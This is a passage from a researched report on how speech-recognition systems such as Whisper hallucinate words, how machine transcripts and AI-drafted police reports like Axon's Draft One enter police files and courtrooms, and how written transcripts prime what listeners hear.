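The best-known measurement of hallucination on real speech is now mainly of historical interest. Koenecke and colleagues took nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and cut them into 13,140 clips of about a sentence each. They ran the clips through Whisper once in April 2023 and again in May, then looked for clips where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words. They checked these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 clips.

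Whisper hallucinated in about 1% of the clips, but that amounted to nearly five hallucinations for every hour of recording. The researchers judged that 38% of the hallucinated transcripts were potentially harmful because they contained violence, invented facts about people or false claims to authority. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". The method probably missed some cases, since it compared two transcripts of each clip and could not detect a hallucination that was identical in both.

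By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 clips still produced hallucinations. The researchers found no comparable hallucinations in transcripts from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. That conclusion was stronger than the evidence, because they had chosen the 187 clips on the basis that Whisper had failed on them. Another company's system might have failed on different clips.

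A low rate of hallucination per clip can still affect many long recordings. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one conversation, a woman was talking about her mother's death, and Whisper added the German for "My wife, whom I loved so much". The sentence fits the subject, so a reader without the recording would have little reason to question it.

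Koenecke and colleagues also found more hallucinations for speakers with aphasia, in 1.7% of clips compared with 1.2% for other speakers. They suspected that the cause was pauses, which took up 41% of the aphasic speakers' recordings and 15% of the other speakers'. But within each group, the clips with hallucinations had only slightly more silence than the clips without. The experiments that added silence to speech are stronger evidence that pauses cause hallucinations, because they kept the words the same.

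Hallucinations also become more common as recordings differ more from clear, read speech. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on up to 1,000 clips from each of several collections, using a language model to compare each transcript with the correct one. By this method, Whisper large-v3 hallucinated in 0.3% of audiobook clips, 10.1% of clips from meetings, 15.4% of clips of Supreme Court speech and 15.8% of clips recorded in homes. The study's measure of how far each collection differed from the audiobooks had a correlation of 0.91 with the increase in hallucinations.

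The trend is more reliable than the exact rates. The language model received only text, so it could not check whether a wrong phrase sounded like the right one. In one published example, a speaker cites a case called "Patel" and a page number, which Whisper transcribed as "How much is the tail?" The language model labelled this a hallucination, although "Patel" and "the tail" sound alike. Two human judges agreed with each other on 71% of a sample, and the language model's labels matched a human's on 60%.

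For *HALAS*, Barański and colleagues ran seven speech recognition systems on recordings of company earnings calls and selected 3,611 clips on which the systems disagreed most. Two annotators checked every transcript against the audio, and a third settled any differences. The share of these clips with hallucinations ranged from 21.4% for CrisperWhisper to 43.8% for Whisper large-v2. Nvidia's Parakeet, which is not a version of OpenAI's Whisper, had a rate of 33.7%, so the problem was clearly not confined to OpenAI's models.

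The researchers chose difficult clips, so these rates don't show how often hallucinations occur in ordinary use. They are more relevant to indistinct recordings, which are also difficult. Most hallucinations were short phrases such as "okay" and "thank you", but a language model rated more than a quarter of each system's hallucinations as severely changing the meaning. Some occurred in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%.

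### Words for speech that nobody can make out

All of these counts depend on someone knowing what the recording contains. Harrington and colleagues had no agreed wording for the 69 unintelligible places in their recordings, and CrisperWhisper filled 57 of them with words. Elsewhere they found only one hallucination-like error, the repeated 15-word utterance.

That single error comes only from speech that people could understand, so it doesn't show that hallucination is almost solved for clear recordings. The total for about 65 minutes of speech would be 58 if all 57 supplied passages were hallucinations, and zero under a definition that excludes both these passages and repetition.

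It is reasonable to doubt that the 57 passages are hallucinations. Someone was speaking, and the software may have used real traces of the words. In some laboratory tests it recognises noisy speech better than people do, so a passage that three linguists could not make out could still contain enough information for a machine. The *HALAS* definition is hard to apply here, because it is difficult to tell whether text corresponds to speech sounds that people cannot identify. *HALAS* had the same problem and marked 14% of its examples as inaudible.

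Sayed and colleagues offer a more useful distinction, using "grounding failure" for any output that the sound does not adequately determine, fluent or not. The question is then how much the software's wording depended on the recording. Researchers could test this by keeping the unclear passage the same and changing the speech around it. If the words transcribed for the passage also changed, they came largely from the context. If they stayed the same, the sound probably had more influence, although the words could still be wrong.

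Until someone runs such a test, "unverified" describes the 57 passages better than "hallucinated". The practical problem is the same either way, because nothing in the transcript marks these words as doubtful.

### Detecting and preventing hallucinations

The most effective simple remedy is to remove the parts without speech before transcription. In their 2025 tests on speech with added sounds, Barański and colleagues found that using a speech detector called Silero lowered the share of files with detected hallucinations from 21.3% to 0.2%, and the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%. Deleting loops and common hallucinated phrases from the transcript lowered the error rate to 17.1% without the detector and 6.5% with it.

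Lists of commonly hallucinated phrases can flag real speech, since people do say "thank you". Barański and colleagues therefore left the most ordinary phrases off their list, even though these were among the most common hallucinations. A list also cannot catch new hallucinations.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tried to change what happens inside the decoder. They ran clips without speech through Whisper and recorded the decoder's internal values, comparing clips that produced text with clips that Whisper correctly rejected. From the differences they identified a few directions, B, that were associated with hallucination. During transcription, they removed the part of the internal values h that lay along those directions:

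h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

α sets how much to remove, and a value of 1 removes all of it. The removal raises Whisper's estimated probability that a passage contains no speech, so Whisper's own check discards more of the false text. The "gated" version makes the change only when Whisper already gives at least a small probability (5% for the large model) that nobody is speaking.

The researchers compared the methods on three sets of sounds without speech, and on audiobook recordings to see what happened to real speech. The results for Whisper large-v3 show the trade-off:

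| Method | Clips without speech that produced text | Word error rate on clear audiobooks | Clear speech clips wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| List of common phrases | 44.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Speech detector (WhisperX) | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Gated projection | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Projection on every clip | 0.9% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

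The speech detector looks like the better choice here, since it prevents nearly as many hallucinations as gated projection and loses no clear speech. But audiobooks are an easy test for a detector. It may classify a whisper at the far end of a room as background noise, and if it removes the whisper, the transcript will not show that anything is missing. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping uncertain passages and marking them for a person to check, which would suit evidence better than deleting them.

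Retraining involves a similar trade-off. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training. It was less likely than Whisper large-v3 to write anything, whether or not someone was speaking. It wrote words for 16.7% of the background-hiss recordings, compared with 61.9% for large-v3, but it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8%. It also omitted all the speech in 58% of clips containing repeated words.

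Zolkepli therefore trained on both kinds of example, using synthetic voices to say the phrases that Whisper often hallucinates. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the hiss recordings and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, while its error rate on audiobooks rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4.1%. On real recordings without voices, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time. Zolkepli had selected those recordings because they made an earlier model fail, so they are harder than average, but the result still shows that the method works much better on artificial silence than on real noise.

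None of these tests shows how to stop hallucinations during unclear speech, when a detector would correctly report that someone is talking. The *HALAS* results give some evidence that retraining helps there. CrisperWhisper, a retrained version of Whisper large-v2, hallucinated on about half as many of the same clips as the original.

Another option is to leave the transcript unchanged and warn the reader of possible hallucinations. Whisper's confidence scores are a poor basis for such warnings, as the police radio tests also showed. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) used the *HALAS* clips to train a detector on Whisper's three built-in warning measures. Its F1 score was 23.6%, where 100% is perfect. F1 combines the share of hallucinations a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are right. A general-purpose language model given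 only the transcript scored 32.8%.

A detector that used the decoder's internal values did much better. It found two-thirds of the transcripts with hallucinations, and 58% of its warnings were right. Combining it with measures of the text raised the share of correct warnings to 71%, but some of those measures require a correct transcript, which does not exist for an indistinct recording. The hallucinations that every method missed were almost all single small words, such as "was" and "the".

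### The systems of late 2026

Many newer systems connect a speech encoder to a general-purpose large language model, which writes the transcript. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (October 2026) reports that these systems still produce text that departs from the speech. This is unsurprising, because a better language model is also better at continuing a sentence without the audio.

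Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR seem to produce text from noise less often than Whisper does. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested them on noise recordings that should have produced no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files and FunASR for 29.3%. The researchers' own system, which they trained to recognise when a signal was uncertain, produced text for only 4.5%, but they also put together the test. Whisper's rates come from other recordings, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

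Short interruptions remain a problem. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) inserted three or five bursts of noise into recordings, each lasting less than half a second, without removing any speech. Across seven widely used commercial and open systems, the average word error rate rose from 19.9% to 87.6% for English conversation, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% for English read aloud. The average error rates for Japanese and Korean conversation passed 100%, which is possible only when systems add text. A few systems that failed badly may account for much of these averages.

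The same researchers warn that software may complete a sentence that breaks off, for example by turning "delete" into "delete all". Covert recordings contain many such fragments, because people interrupt each other and move out of range.

A police force may not be using the newest systems. According to Zolkepli, people still download Whisper large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month from the main public library of AI models, roughly eight times as often as its nearest open rival, Parakeet. Developers also train newer systems, including Parakeet, on transcripts that Whisper produced. They filter out the hallucinations first, but this removes examples from which the new system could have learned when to write nothing.

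## How machine transcripts reach police files and courtrooms

A machine transcript can affect a criminal case even if no jury ever sees it. In the Metropolitan Police, officers may use one to prepare the summary of a suspect's interview that prosecutors read when deciding whether to bring charges. They may not rely on it at trial, which requires a typist's transcript. Detective Sergeant Ben Stephenson, who described these rules to the Public Services Committee in September 2025, said the request for the typed version can come months or years after the interview. If the software turns a denial into an admission and the officer doesn't notice, a prosecutor may rely on the error long before a typist listens to the recording.

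### Transcripts in evidence storage systems

In Axon Evidence, a police storage system made by the American company Axon, transcription can start automatically soon after an officer switches off a body camera, according to the *Draft One User Guide* (2026). The recording and the transcript are stored side by side, and nothing requires a reader to play the recording.

When an administrator creates a new type of user account in Axon Evidence, the default settings let those users read transcripts but not watch the video or hear the audio. They can still use a transcript to generate a police report, but they cannot check the transcript against the recording unless the administrator changes the setting.

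Harrington strongly advises against using the one-click transcription in storage systems to generate evidence, because an unreliable transcript could prime the officers on the case and end up in evidence without proper checking.

The case for using these transcripts to search recordings is better. Guillaume Delepine runs Longeye, a startup testing AI that searches jail calls, interviews and police footage for evidence. In Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), he says that about 70% of investigators lack the time to review all the digital evidence they collect. He tells police to use the software to find the important moment in a recording, then take that moment to court rather than the chatbot's output.

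A false match in a transcript search does little harm if somebody then plays the recording, but a missed match is harder to discover. If the software leaves out a sentence that would have helped the defence, the search won't find it, and the investigator may never play that part of the recording.

### Police interviews in England and Wales

Police forces have good reasons to want help transcribing interviews. Stephenson said that a typist takes around a day to transcribe 30 minutes of audio. By one committee member's count, the forces of England and Wales employ about 320 typists, 89 of them at the Metropolitan Police. Most of that force's typists have been there for more than 15 years, and new recruits can wait up to a year for security vetting. Typists also hear distressing accounts that, unlike police officers, they are not trained to deal with. Greater Manchester Police has not recruited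 a typist for over a decade.

Specialist crime units in the Metropolitan Police have run small, informal trials of AI transcription, according to Detective Inspector Richard Kempshall. The software was much faster than the typists but made more errors, and in one case it added a third person to a conversation. Kempshall gave no figures, so it is unclear how much of the time saved on typing went into corrections. He said his units could spare officers for the extra checking, but other parts of the force might not be able to. Greater Manchester Police looked at the technology and decided it was not accurate enough for interview transcripts, partly because of the region's accents.

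A committee member cited evidence from the linguist James Tompkinson that five police forces had started using automated transcription. Freedom of information requests by Harrington and her colleagues showed that police are interested in using it beyond interviews. More forces are likely to adopt it, since the British government has committed £115 million to Police.AI, a national programme for AI in policing.

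The officer in charge of a case has to check any interview transcript produced for trial, whether a person or a machine produced it, and sign a statement that it is accurate. That officer may not have conducted the interview and so may have no memory of it. Stephenson acknowledged that officers also have heavy caseloads. An officer who signs takes responsibility for the transcript, but the signature is not proof that he or she played the whole recording.

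The prosecution and defence then receive the transcript and can also get the digital recording. Kempshall thought AI transcripts were probably already good enough as reference documents, which lawyers can search and mark up, but that the recording would always be better evidence of what somebody said.

The distinction between a reference document and evidence is easy to lose when one side gives the other, or the judge, a machine transcript just for convenience. A busy lawyer may quote from it in a written argument without listening to that part of the recording, and the other side may reply to the quotation. Both are then treating the transcript as evidence, although nobody has decided that it is reliable enough.

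### Draft One, from audio to signature

In the United States, software also turns body-camera transcripts into police reports. A police report is often the only official account of an incident, and prosecutors may rely on it when deciding what to do with a case. Axon's product for writing them, Draft One, works in six steps:

1. The officer stops recording. The audio uploads, and speech recognition software transcribes it. Draft One is ready to use five minutes after the recording ends.
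2. The officer selects one or more recordings. The system labels files with poor audio "not recommended".
3. The officer enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest, then chooses a length of between about 200 and 800 words.
4. Draft One analyses the transcript and suggests details to add. The officer can type or dictate them, or skip this step.
5. A language model writes the report, by default in the first person, as if the officer were speaking. It leaves marked gaps where the transcript lacks information.
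6. The officer edits the draft, fills in or deletes the gaps, and types his or her name under a statement accepting responsibility for it.

The civil liberties organisation ACLU (2024) identified Draft One's language model at the time as OpenAI's GPT-4. The model works from the transcript, and Draft One does not analyse the video. A speech recognition error can therefore pass into the report, where it may be harder to notice because the language model can turn an odd line that a reader might question into a normal sentence in the officer's voice.

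The language model can also misinterpret correctly transcribed words. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One using public records and Axon's manuals. It gives the example of someone who keeps saying "yeah" to show that they are listening. A report could present this as agreement with the officer, or even as a confession (EFF, 2025).

Axon advises officers in noisy places to repeat what people tell them, because a body camera records its wearer's voice best. Draft One supports only English, so Axon also advises officers who can translate to do so aloud. Both practices should produce fuller transcripts, but the clearest version of a suspect's words may then be the officer's. If the officer mishears or mistranslates the suspect and nobody objects, the software may accurately transcribe the officer's mistake.

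In the default statement, officers confirm that they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it accurately represents their "recollection". They can play the recording next to the draft, but Draft One doesn't require them to. They can also copy up to half of the draft, in short pieces, before the software prompts them to sign.

Recollection is an awkward standard, as a trial of report-writing software in Oklahoma City shows. A sergeant there spent nearly an hour searching for suspects with his dog, and the software drafted his report in eight seconds (Fortune, 2024). He called the draft 100% accurate and better than he could have written. It included the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned but the sergeant did not remember hearing.

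The sergeant could not confirm the colour from his own memory of the conversation, though the software may well have picked up a useful fact. In The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, warns that an officer may absorb details from an AI draft and later testify to them as memories.

### The officer who turned into a frog

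In December 2025, an AI program produced a report in which a police officer in Heber City, Utah, turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel explained in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that the software had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background of the body camera recording.

The Park Record has a different version. Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council about a frog report in late October, but he said it came from the police in West Jordan, where his son-in-law works. That report also included a magic book that began granting wishes, and Sever thought "Harry Potter" had been on television. The two stories may describe separate reports or one that changed in the retelling.

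Neither account names the program that wrote the report. Heber City was testing Draft One and a cheaper rival, Code Four, which analyses video as well as audio. If Code Four wrote the report, its video analysis did not prevent the mistake.

The accounts do agree that a microphone picked up film dialogue and the report-writing software treated it as part of the incident. The speech recognition could have transcribed every line of the film correctly without marking that the voices came from a television. A language model asked to describe the incident would then have had no reliable way to tell the film's characters from the people in the room.

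Nobody is likely to believe that an officer became a frog, but if the television had been showing a crime drama, the report might have said that someone in the house mentioned a gun. An officer reading that an hour later would have much less reason to question it.

### Checking and the time it takes

Axon offers optional settings to make officers read their drafts. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that an international spy network consisted of highly trained squirrels, and the officer must remove them before submitting the report. Another requires the officer to edit a minimum share of the words, from 10% to 40%. Deleting or moving words counts towards that minimum.

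These settings can show that an officer has looked at the draft, but not that it matches the recording. An officer could delete the planted errors, shorten a few sentences and leave a false quotation in place. The default restrictions on when officers may use Draft One probably do more to limit harm. Unless a department changes them, the software will not write reports on felonies or incidents that led to an arrest.

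Checking also takes up some of the time the software saves. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, tried Draft One with six deputies for 90 days. The office considered the inserted errors essential but found the time savings less impressive with them switched on, and it did not buy the product. Heber City had the setting off during its trial, and Sever had not known it existed.

By May 2026, Heber City police were using AI to write reports. Sever said that a report that used to take an hour now took about ten minutes and was better than what officers had written before (KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026)). Keel estimated that he saved six to eight hours a week. Microsoft has published a claim that most officers using Draft One halve their writing time and that some agencies save up to 82%. EFF found more mixed results, with some agencies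 reporting no real saving.

Most of these figures are estimates by users or people promoting the software. The experiences of Summit County and Heber City suggest that savings depend on how carefully officers check the drafts, but two small departments are too few to establish this. Some of the work may also shift to defence lawyers. Ferguson expects them to watch more body-camera footage because they cannot assume an AI-drafted report is accurate, which would add to public defenders' workload.

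The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any narrative written with the help of AI. It said it did not fear the technology and hoped such reports would become reliable enough to use.

### What California and Utah require

Draft One originally kept no copy of what the AI had written after the officer pasted the edited text into the police database and closed the window. An Axon product manager said that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. If a report contained a false statement, the defence could not find out whether it came from the software or the officer.

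In December 2025, Axon added an option to keep the original drafts, which it said would help agencies comply with new legislation. California's *Penal Code section 13663*, in force since January 2026, is stricter than Utah's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect in May 2025.

| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Documents covered | Official police reports | Police reports and other law enforcement records |
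| Disclosure | Names every AI program used and states that AI wrote the report fully or in part | States that the document contains AI-generated content |
| Signature or certification | Officer verifies having reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct" | Author certifies having read and reviewed it for accuracy |
| First AI draft | Agency keeps it as long as the final report | No requirement |
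| Record of use | Agency records who used the AI and any footage used | No requirement |

California's retention rule lets people compare the AI's draft with the version the officer signed. Officers there must also vouch for the facts, a higher standard than Axon's default statement about their recollection. Police departments in California cannot use Draft One with its default settings, because it does not keep drafts unless an administrator turns that option on.

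Even the saved draft may contain details that the officer typed or dictated before the language model wrote anything, and Draft One does not keep those notes. So someone comparing the two versions could mistake the officer's addition for something the software took from the recording. California's law doesn't mention the machine transcript behind the draft. A defence lawyer would need that transcript, as well as the recording, to work out whether an error came from the speech recognition or the language model. Neither state requires the officer who signs the report to listen to the recording.

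Utah's law covers more kinds of document and might apply to transcripts as well as reports. It defines generative AI as technology that can create content, including text, from patterns learned from large amounts of data. Modern speech recognition arguably fits that definition, but the law does not mention transcription.

Disclosure notices help anyone investigating these systems find the reports written with them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a notice on each AI-assisted report, so it could find more than 3,000 of them by searching for "Draft One". The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list theirs. Axon's current guide describes a usage report that covers every officer in an agency.

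The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would also have required each police agency to disclose whether it used safeguards such as inserted errors, minimum editing and limits on the types of crime, and whether officers could switch them off. The state Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but FastDemocracy's legislative history, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), shows that the House sent it back in March without passing it.

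### Errors in a court's own record

The official record of a hearing serves a different purpose from a transcript of evidence. Jurors hear witnesses speak in the courtroom, so a mistake in the written record does not change what they heard. But appeal judges were not there, so they depend on the record to decide whether the trial was fair.

On 23 July 2026, the Indiana Court of Appeals criticised the record in *Williams v. State*, the case of a man sentenced to 40 years after selling drugs to someone who then died of an overdose. Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026) quotes the court's footnote, which lists wrong names and many typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony, questions or objections. The record also attributed an objection to the bailiff and the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court.

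The court thought generative AI might have helped prepare the transcript. It accepted that AI could be useful but said people who use it must proofread the results. The errors did not prevent the court from reviewing the case. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* names Judge Paul Felix as the author of the footnote, while Language Log's *Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026) names Judge Jeffrey Marchal.

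Language Log, a linguistics blog, argues that the court had the wrong technology in mind and that the errors came from ordinary speech recognition and software that works out who is speaking. The swapped speakers fit that explanation, since AI transcripts of police video also mix up speakers. But the court inferred the use of AI from the errors alone, and a careless person could have made some of them. The distinction between the technologies is also less clear than it was, because some speech recognition systems now use a general-purpose language model to write the transcript.

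Simple Justice, a legal blog, expresses doubt that proofreading by lawyers will solve the problem. Trial lawyers may not remember exactly who said what, and a new lawyer who takes over for the appeal did not attend the trial. People who attended a hearing can still often tell that a transcript is wrong if it attributes an objection to the bailiff, but someone proofreading the transcript of a covert recording usually has no memory of the conversation to check it against.

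## Why written words change what people hear

Priming works because listeners combine the sound with what they expect to hear, so they may accept a wrong word that sounds only roughly like the right one. In an American murder case, prosecutors accused Kathy Carpenter of killing Nancy Pfister, whose body she had reported to the emergency services. Their transcript of the call read "I saw blood on her forehead". Carpenter said she had not looked under the sheet covering the body, so the sentence suggested that she was the killer. The defence re-examined the recording and showed that she had said "headboard", according to Neil, Higham and Fox (2020), in *Can You Trust What You Hear?* The error was hard to notice because both words fit the scene.

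### The missing "s"

In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970), the psychologist Richard Warren showed that people can hear a speech sound that is not in the recording. He recorded a sentence about state governors meeting their "legislatures" and replaced 120 milliseconds of it with a cough of the same length. This removed the first "s" in "legislatures" and the parts of the neighbouring sounds that might have hinted at it.

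Twenty students listened through headphones. They then received the sentence in writing, circled the place where they had heard the cough and reported whether it had replaced any speech. Nineteen said no sound was missing, and the other student chose the wrong sound. Nobody placed the cough correctly, and half put it outside the word. Another 20 students heard a tone instead of a cough, and all of them thought the speech was complete.

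When Warren left the gap silent, however, listeners noticed it. A covert recording is more likely to have a door slam or a passing car over part of a word than a silent gap, so listeners may not realise that part of the word is inaudible.

Warren's students restored the right sound because only an "s" would make an English word. The same process can go wrong when several words fit. *Confirmation Bias for Degraded Forensic Audio Evidence* (Giroux, 2022) describes a later experiment in which listeners tended to hear a fragment ending in "-eel" as "peel" if the sentence went on to mention an orange, and as "wheel" if it mentioned an axle. They reported hearing the whole word, even though the word that determined what they heard came after the gap.

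### How expectation can outweigh the sound

A small calculation shows how a transcript could change the result. Suppose a man on a recording says that someone was "muddy", and the transcript has "bloody". Let W be the wrong word, T the true word and X the sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectation, gives the odds after listening:

P(W | X) / P(T | X) = P(W) / P(T) × P(X | W) / P(X | T)

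The first fraction on the right is how much more the listener expects the wrong word than the true one. The second is how well the sound fits the wrong word compared with the true one. Suppose the transcript has made the wrong word nine times as likely in the listener's mind:

| Recording | How strongly the sound favours "muddy" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1.5 to 1 | 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 | "Bloody" wins by 6 to 1 |
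| Clear | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 111 | "Muddy" wins by about 111 to 1 |

Without the transcript, a listener who thought both words equally likely before listening would favour "muddy", the correct word, on either recording. If the listener chooses each word in proportion to its probability, the transcript lowers the chance of choosing correctly on the poor recording from 60% to 14%. It makes almost no difference on the clear one.

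These numbers are an illustration, not a measured model of how people listen. Real listeners can also choose from more than two words, or decide that they can't make out the speech.

### Text that makes speech sound clearer

In *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* (2013), Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues measured how written words affect the way speech sounds. They degraded recordings of single words by splitting them into frequency bands, keeping the rise and fall of loudness in each band and replacing the finer detail with noise. In a pilot test, people identified about 3% of the words with two bands, 17% with four and 68% with eight.

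In the first experiment, 19 people rated the clarity of 360 spoken words from 1 to 8. Text appeared on a screen 0.8 seconds before or after each spoken word began. The text was either the same word, a different word or a row of x's. Seeing the same word made the speech seem clearer than seeing x's did, and seeing a different word made it seem less clear. The effect was stronger when the text came first.

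The correct text helped listeners most when the sound quality was intermediate. It still helped when the speech was almost completely unintelligible, but less. Listeners seem to need to hear some speech that they can match to the text.

The third experiment is more relevant to transcripts because it included near misses, such as "pie" for "tie" and "lisp" for "list". Another 19 people rated each word's clarity and then decided whether the written and spoken words were the same. With the two-band recordings, near-miss text made the speech seem about as clear as the right text did. With two and four bands, people judged the near misses to be the same word significantly more than half the time. With eight bands, their judgments were no different from chance.

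Completely different words did not have this effect. *Expectations boost the reconstruction of auditory features*, a study of brain activity in 21 adults, found the same for whole sentences. Its volunteers found degraded speech suddenly much clearer after reading the matching sentence, but not after an unrelated one. A wrong transcript is therefore most likely to mislead people when it sounds roughly like the real words. "Forehead" could pass for "headboard" on a bad line, but "kitchen" probably could not.

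### Listening to a suspect

Beliefs about a speaker can change what listeners hear, even without a transcript. Lange, Thomas and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual biases in the interpretation of auditory evidence*, played people muffled recordings of harmless statements. Some listeners believed the speakers were suspects in criminal interviews, some believed they were job applicants, and others had no information. Those who believed they were hearing suspects were more likely to mishear the statements as incriminating, for example hearing "I never meant to charm her" as "I never meant to harm her".

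Giroux reports an odds ratio of 4.56, meaning that the criminal background multiplied the odds of an incriminating mishearing by about four and a half. That would raise a 10% chance to about 34%.

In a second experiment, Lange and colleagues gave some people transcripts with incriminating errors. These people misheard the recordings as incriminating more often than people who had accurate transcripts or none. Having a transcript also made people misjudge how poor the recordings were. This is a particular problem for anyone who reads a transcript before deciding whether a recording is clear enough for a jury.

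Giroux repeated the first experiment with new recordings and found a smaller effect. Her 417 participants each typed what they heard in 48 muffled statements. Those who thought the speakers were suspects typed incriminating versions 31% of the time, compared with 23% for those who knew nothing about the speakers. Even this difference may be larger than usual, because Giroux had chosen recordings on which the criminal background made a difference in pilot tests. Telling a third group that eyewitnesses had also identified the suspects did not increase the effect; that group typed incriminating versions 28% of the time.

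Her next experiment, with 458 people, compared general suspicion with a wrong transcript. The figures are the average share of statements that people typed in an incriminating form:

| Information before listening | Clear recording | Slightly degraded | Moderately degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19% | 15% |
| The speakers were criminal suspects | 12% | 29% | 27% |
| A transcript with incriminating errors | 22% | 44% | 57% |

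The wrong transcript misled listeners much more than knowing that the speakers were suspects did, and the gap widened as the sound got worse. Compared with no information, the transcript added 17 percentage points on clear recordings and 42 on moderately degraded ones. Knowing that the speakers were suspects added 7 and 12 points, respectively.

Giroux told the people in the transcript group to verify each transcript by listening, and she removed it from the screen before the recording played. Some may have typed what they remembered reading, which would help explain the 22% on recordings that anyone could hear clearly. The experiment therefore shows how often checking failed to correct a wrong transcript, but not how often the checkers heard the wrong words.

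### Why it feels like hearing

People usually know when they are guessing a word, but Warren's listeners did not. Even graduate students and staff who knew the "s" was missing heard it as clearly as the sounds that were present. Listeners are aware of the word they hear but not of how much of it came from the sound, so they cannot correct for their expectations afterwards.

There are two main explanations of how text has this effect. It may change how the brain processes the sound, so that the speech sounds different. Or people may hear the same noise as before and use the text only when deciding what to report. The distinction matters because people should find it easier to reconsider a decision than to undo a perception.

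Sohoglu and colleagues tested the two explanations by varying when the text appeared. In their second experiment, 14 people saw the text at times ranging from 1.6 seconds before a word began to 1.6 seconds after. The effect on clarity was steady whenever the text came first, but it weakened once the text came more than about 120 milliseconds after the word began. Reading takes roughly another 100 milliseconds, so the total is close to the 200 to 300 milliseconds for which people are thought to retain raw sound. If the text affected only a later decision, a short delay should have mattered much less.

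This is good evidence that text can affect hearing itself, though it rests on people's own ratings of single words. Having jurors listen before they read would give them only one unprimed impression, because they would already have read the text whenever they replayed the recording.

Ease may also contribute to the feeling of certainty, since psychologists have found that people tend to trust information that is easy to process. In Giroux's experiment, people given a wrong transcript finished typing moderately degraded statements about a quarter faster than people given no information, and her analysis suggested that this ease accounted for part of the effect. But the timing is weak evidence, because anyone can type a sentence faster after just reading it.

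Memory can produce the same mistakes without any change in hearing. Neil and colleagues showed 84 people videos of mock police interviews with static over the sound. Some saw subtitles that made five harmless phrases incriminating, for example by replacing "grab" with "stab". When asked afterwards what the suspect had said, those viewers gave the false words 54% of the time, compared with 4% for people who saw no subtitles. The researchers think participants mostly confused what they had read with what they had heard. In a second experiment, wrong subtitles did not significantly change how clear people thought the audio was, which also fits a memory explanation. Jurors who deliberate days after hearing a recording could make either kind of mistake.

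### Why a warning may not help

In *Forensic Transcription* (2021), Fraser distinguishes priming from ordinary bias because people cannot control priming by willpower. Her example is the comedian Peter Kay, who suggests to his audience that a singer says "staple the vicar" and then plays the song, which actually contains the words "just let me state for the record". The audience laughs because they hear the ridiculous words even though they know those words must be wrong.

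A general warning also does not identify the wrong words. Listeners still have to find them by comparing the text with the sound, and Neil and colleagues found that people did this badly. People given incriminating subtitles reported a mismatch on 27% of the key phrases, while those given accurate subtitles wrongly reported one on 20%. The difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then tested explicit warnings on 120 people, using a muffled recording. They warned some participants that the transcriber had misheard some words, either before or after the video. A third group saw wrong subtitles and was told only to judge the audio by itself.

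| Group | False words recalled | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No subtitles | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong subtitles, instruction only | 41% | 43% |
| Wrong subtitles, warning before | 27% | 33% |
| Wrong subtitles, warning after | 41% | 47% |

Warning people after the video made no difference to their recall. Warning them beforehand may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant in the full group. It was significant among people who noticed some of the mismatches, so a warning may work mainly for listeners who can already hear that something is wrong.

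Giroux had more success with Canada's model jury instructions on recordings and transcripts. People who received them made fewer incriminating mistakes when they interpreted the recordings straight away, but the instructions made no difference after a week's delay. Warnings can therefore help, but these results give little reason to rely on one given days before a jury deliberates. In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, which reports an experiment with a recording from a real case, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) also doubted that a judge's caution would be enough.

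### What changes in a courtroom

None of these percentages can serve as an error rate for trials. Lange, Giroux and Neil used scripted phrases that, unlike most conversation, needed only a small change to become incriminating. Filters and static also differ from the echo, distance and overlapping voices of a covert recording. The researchers knew which answers were wrong because they wrote the scripts, but a court usually doesn't know which words in a transcript are wrong.

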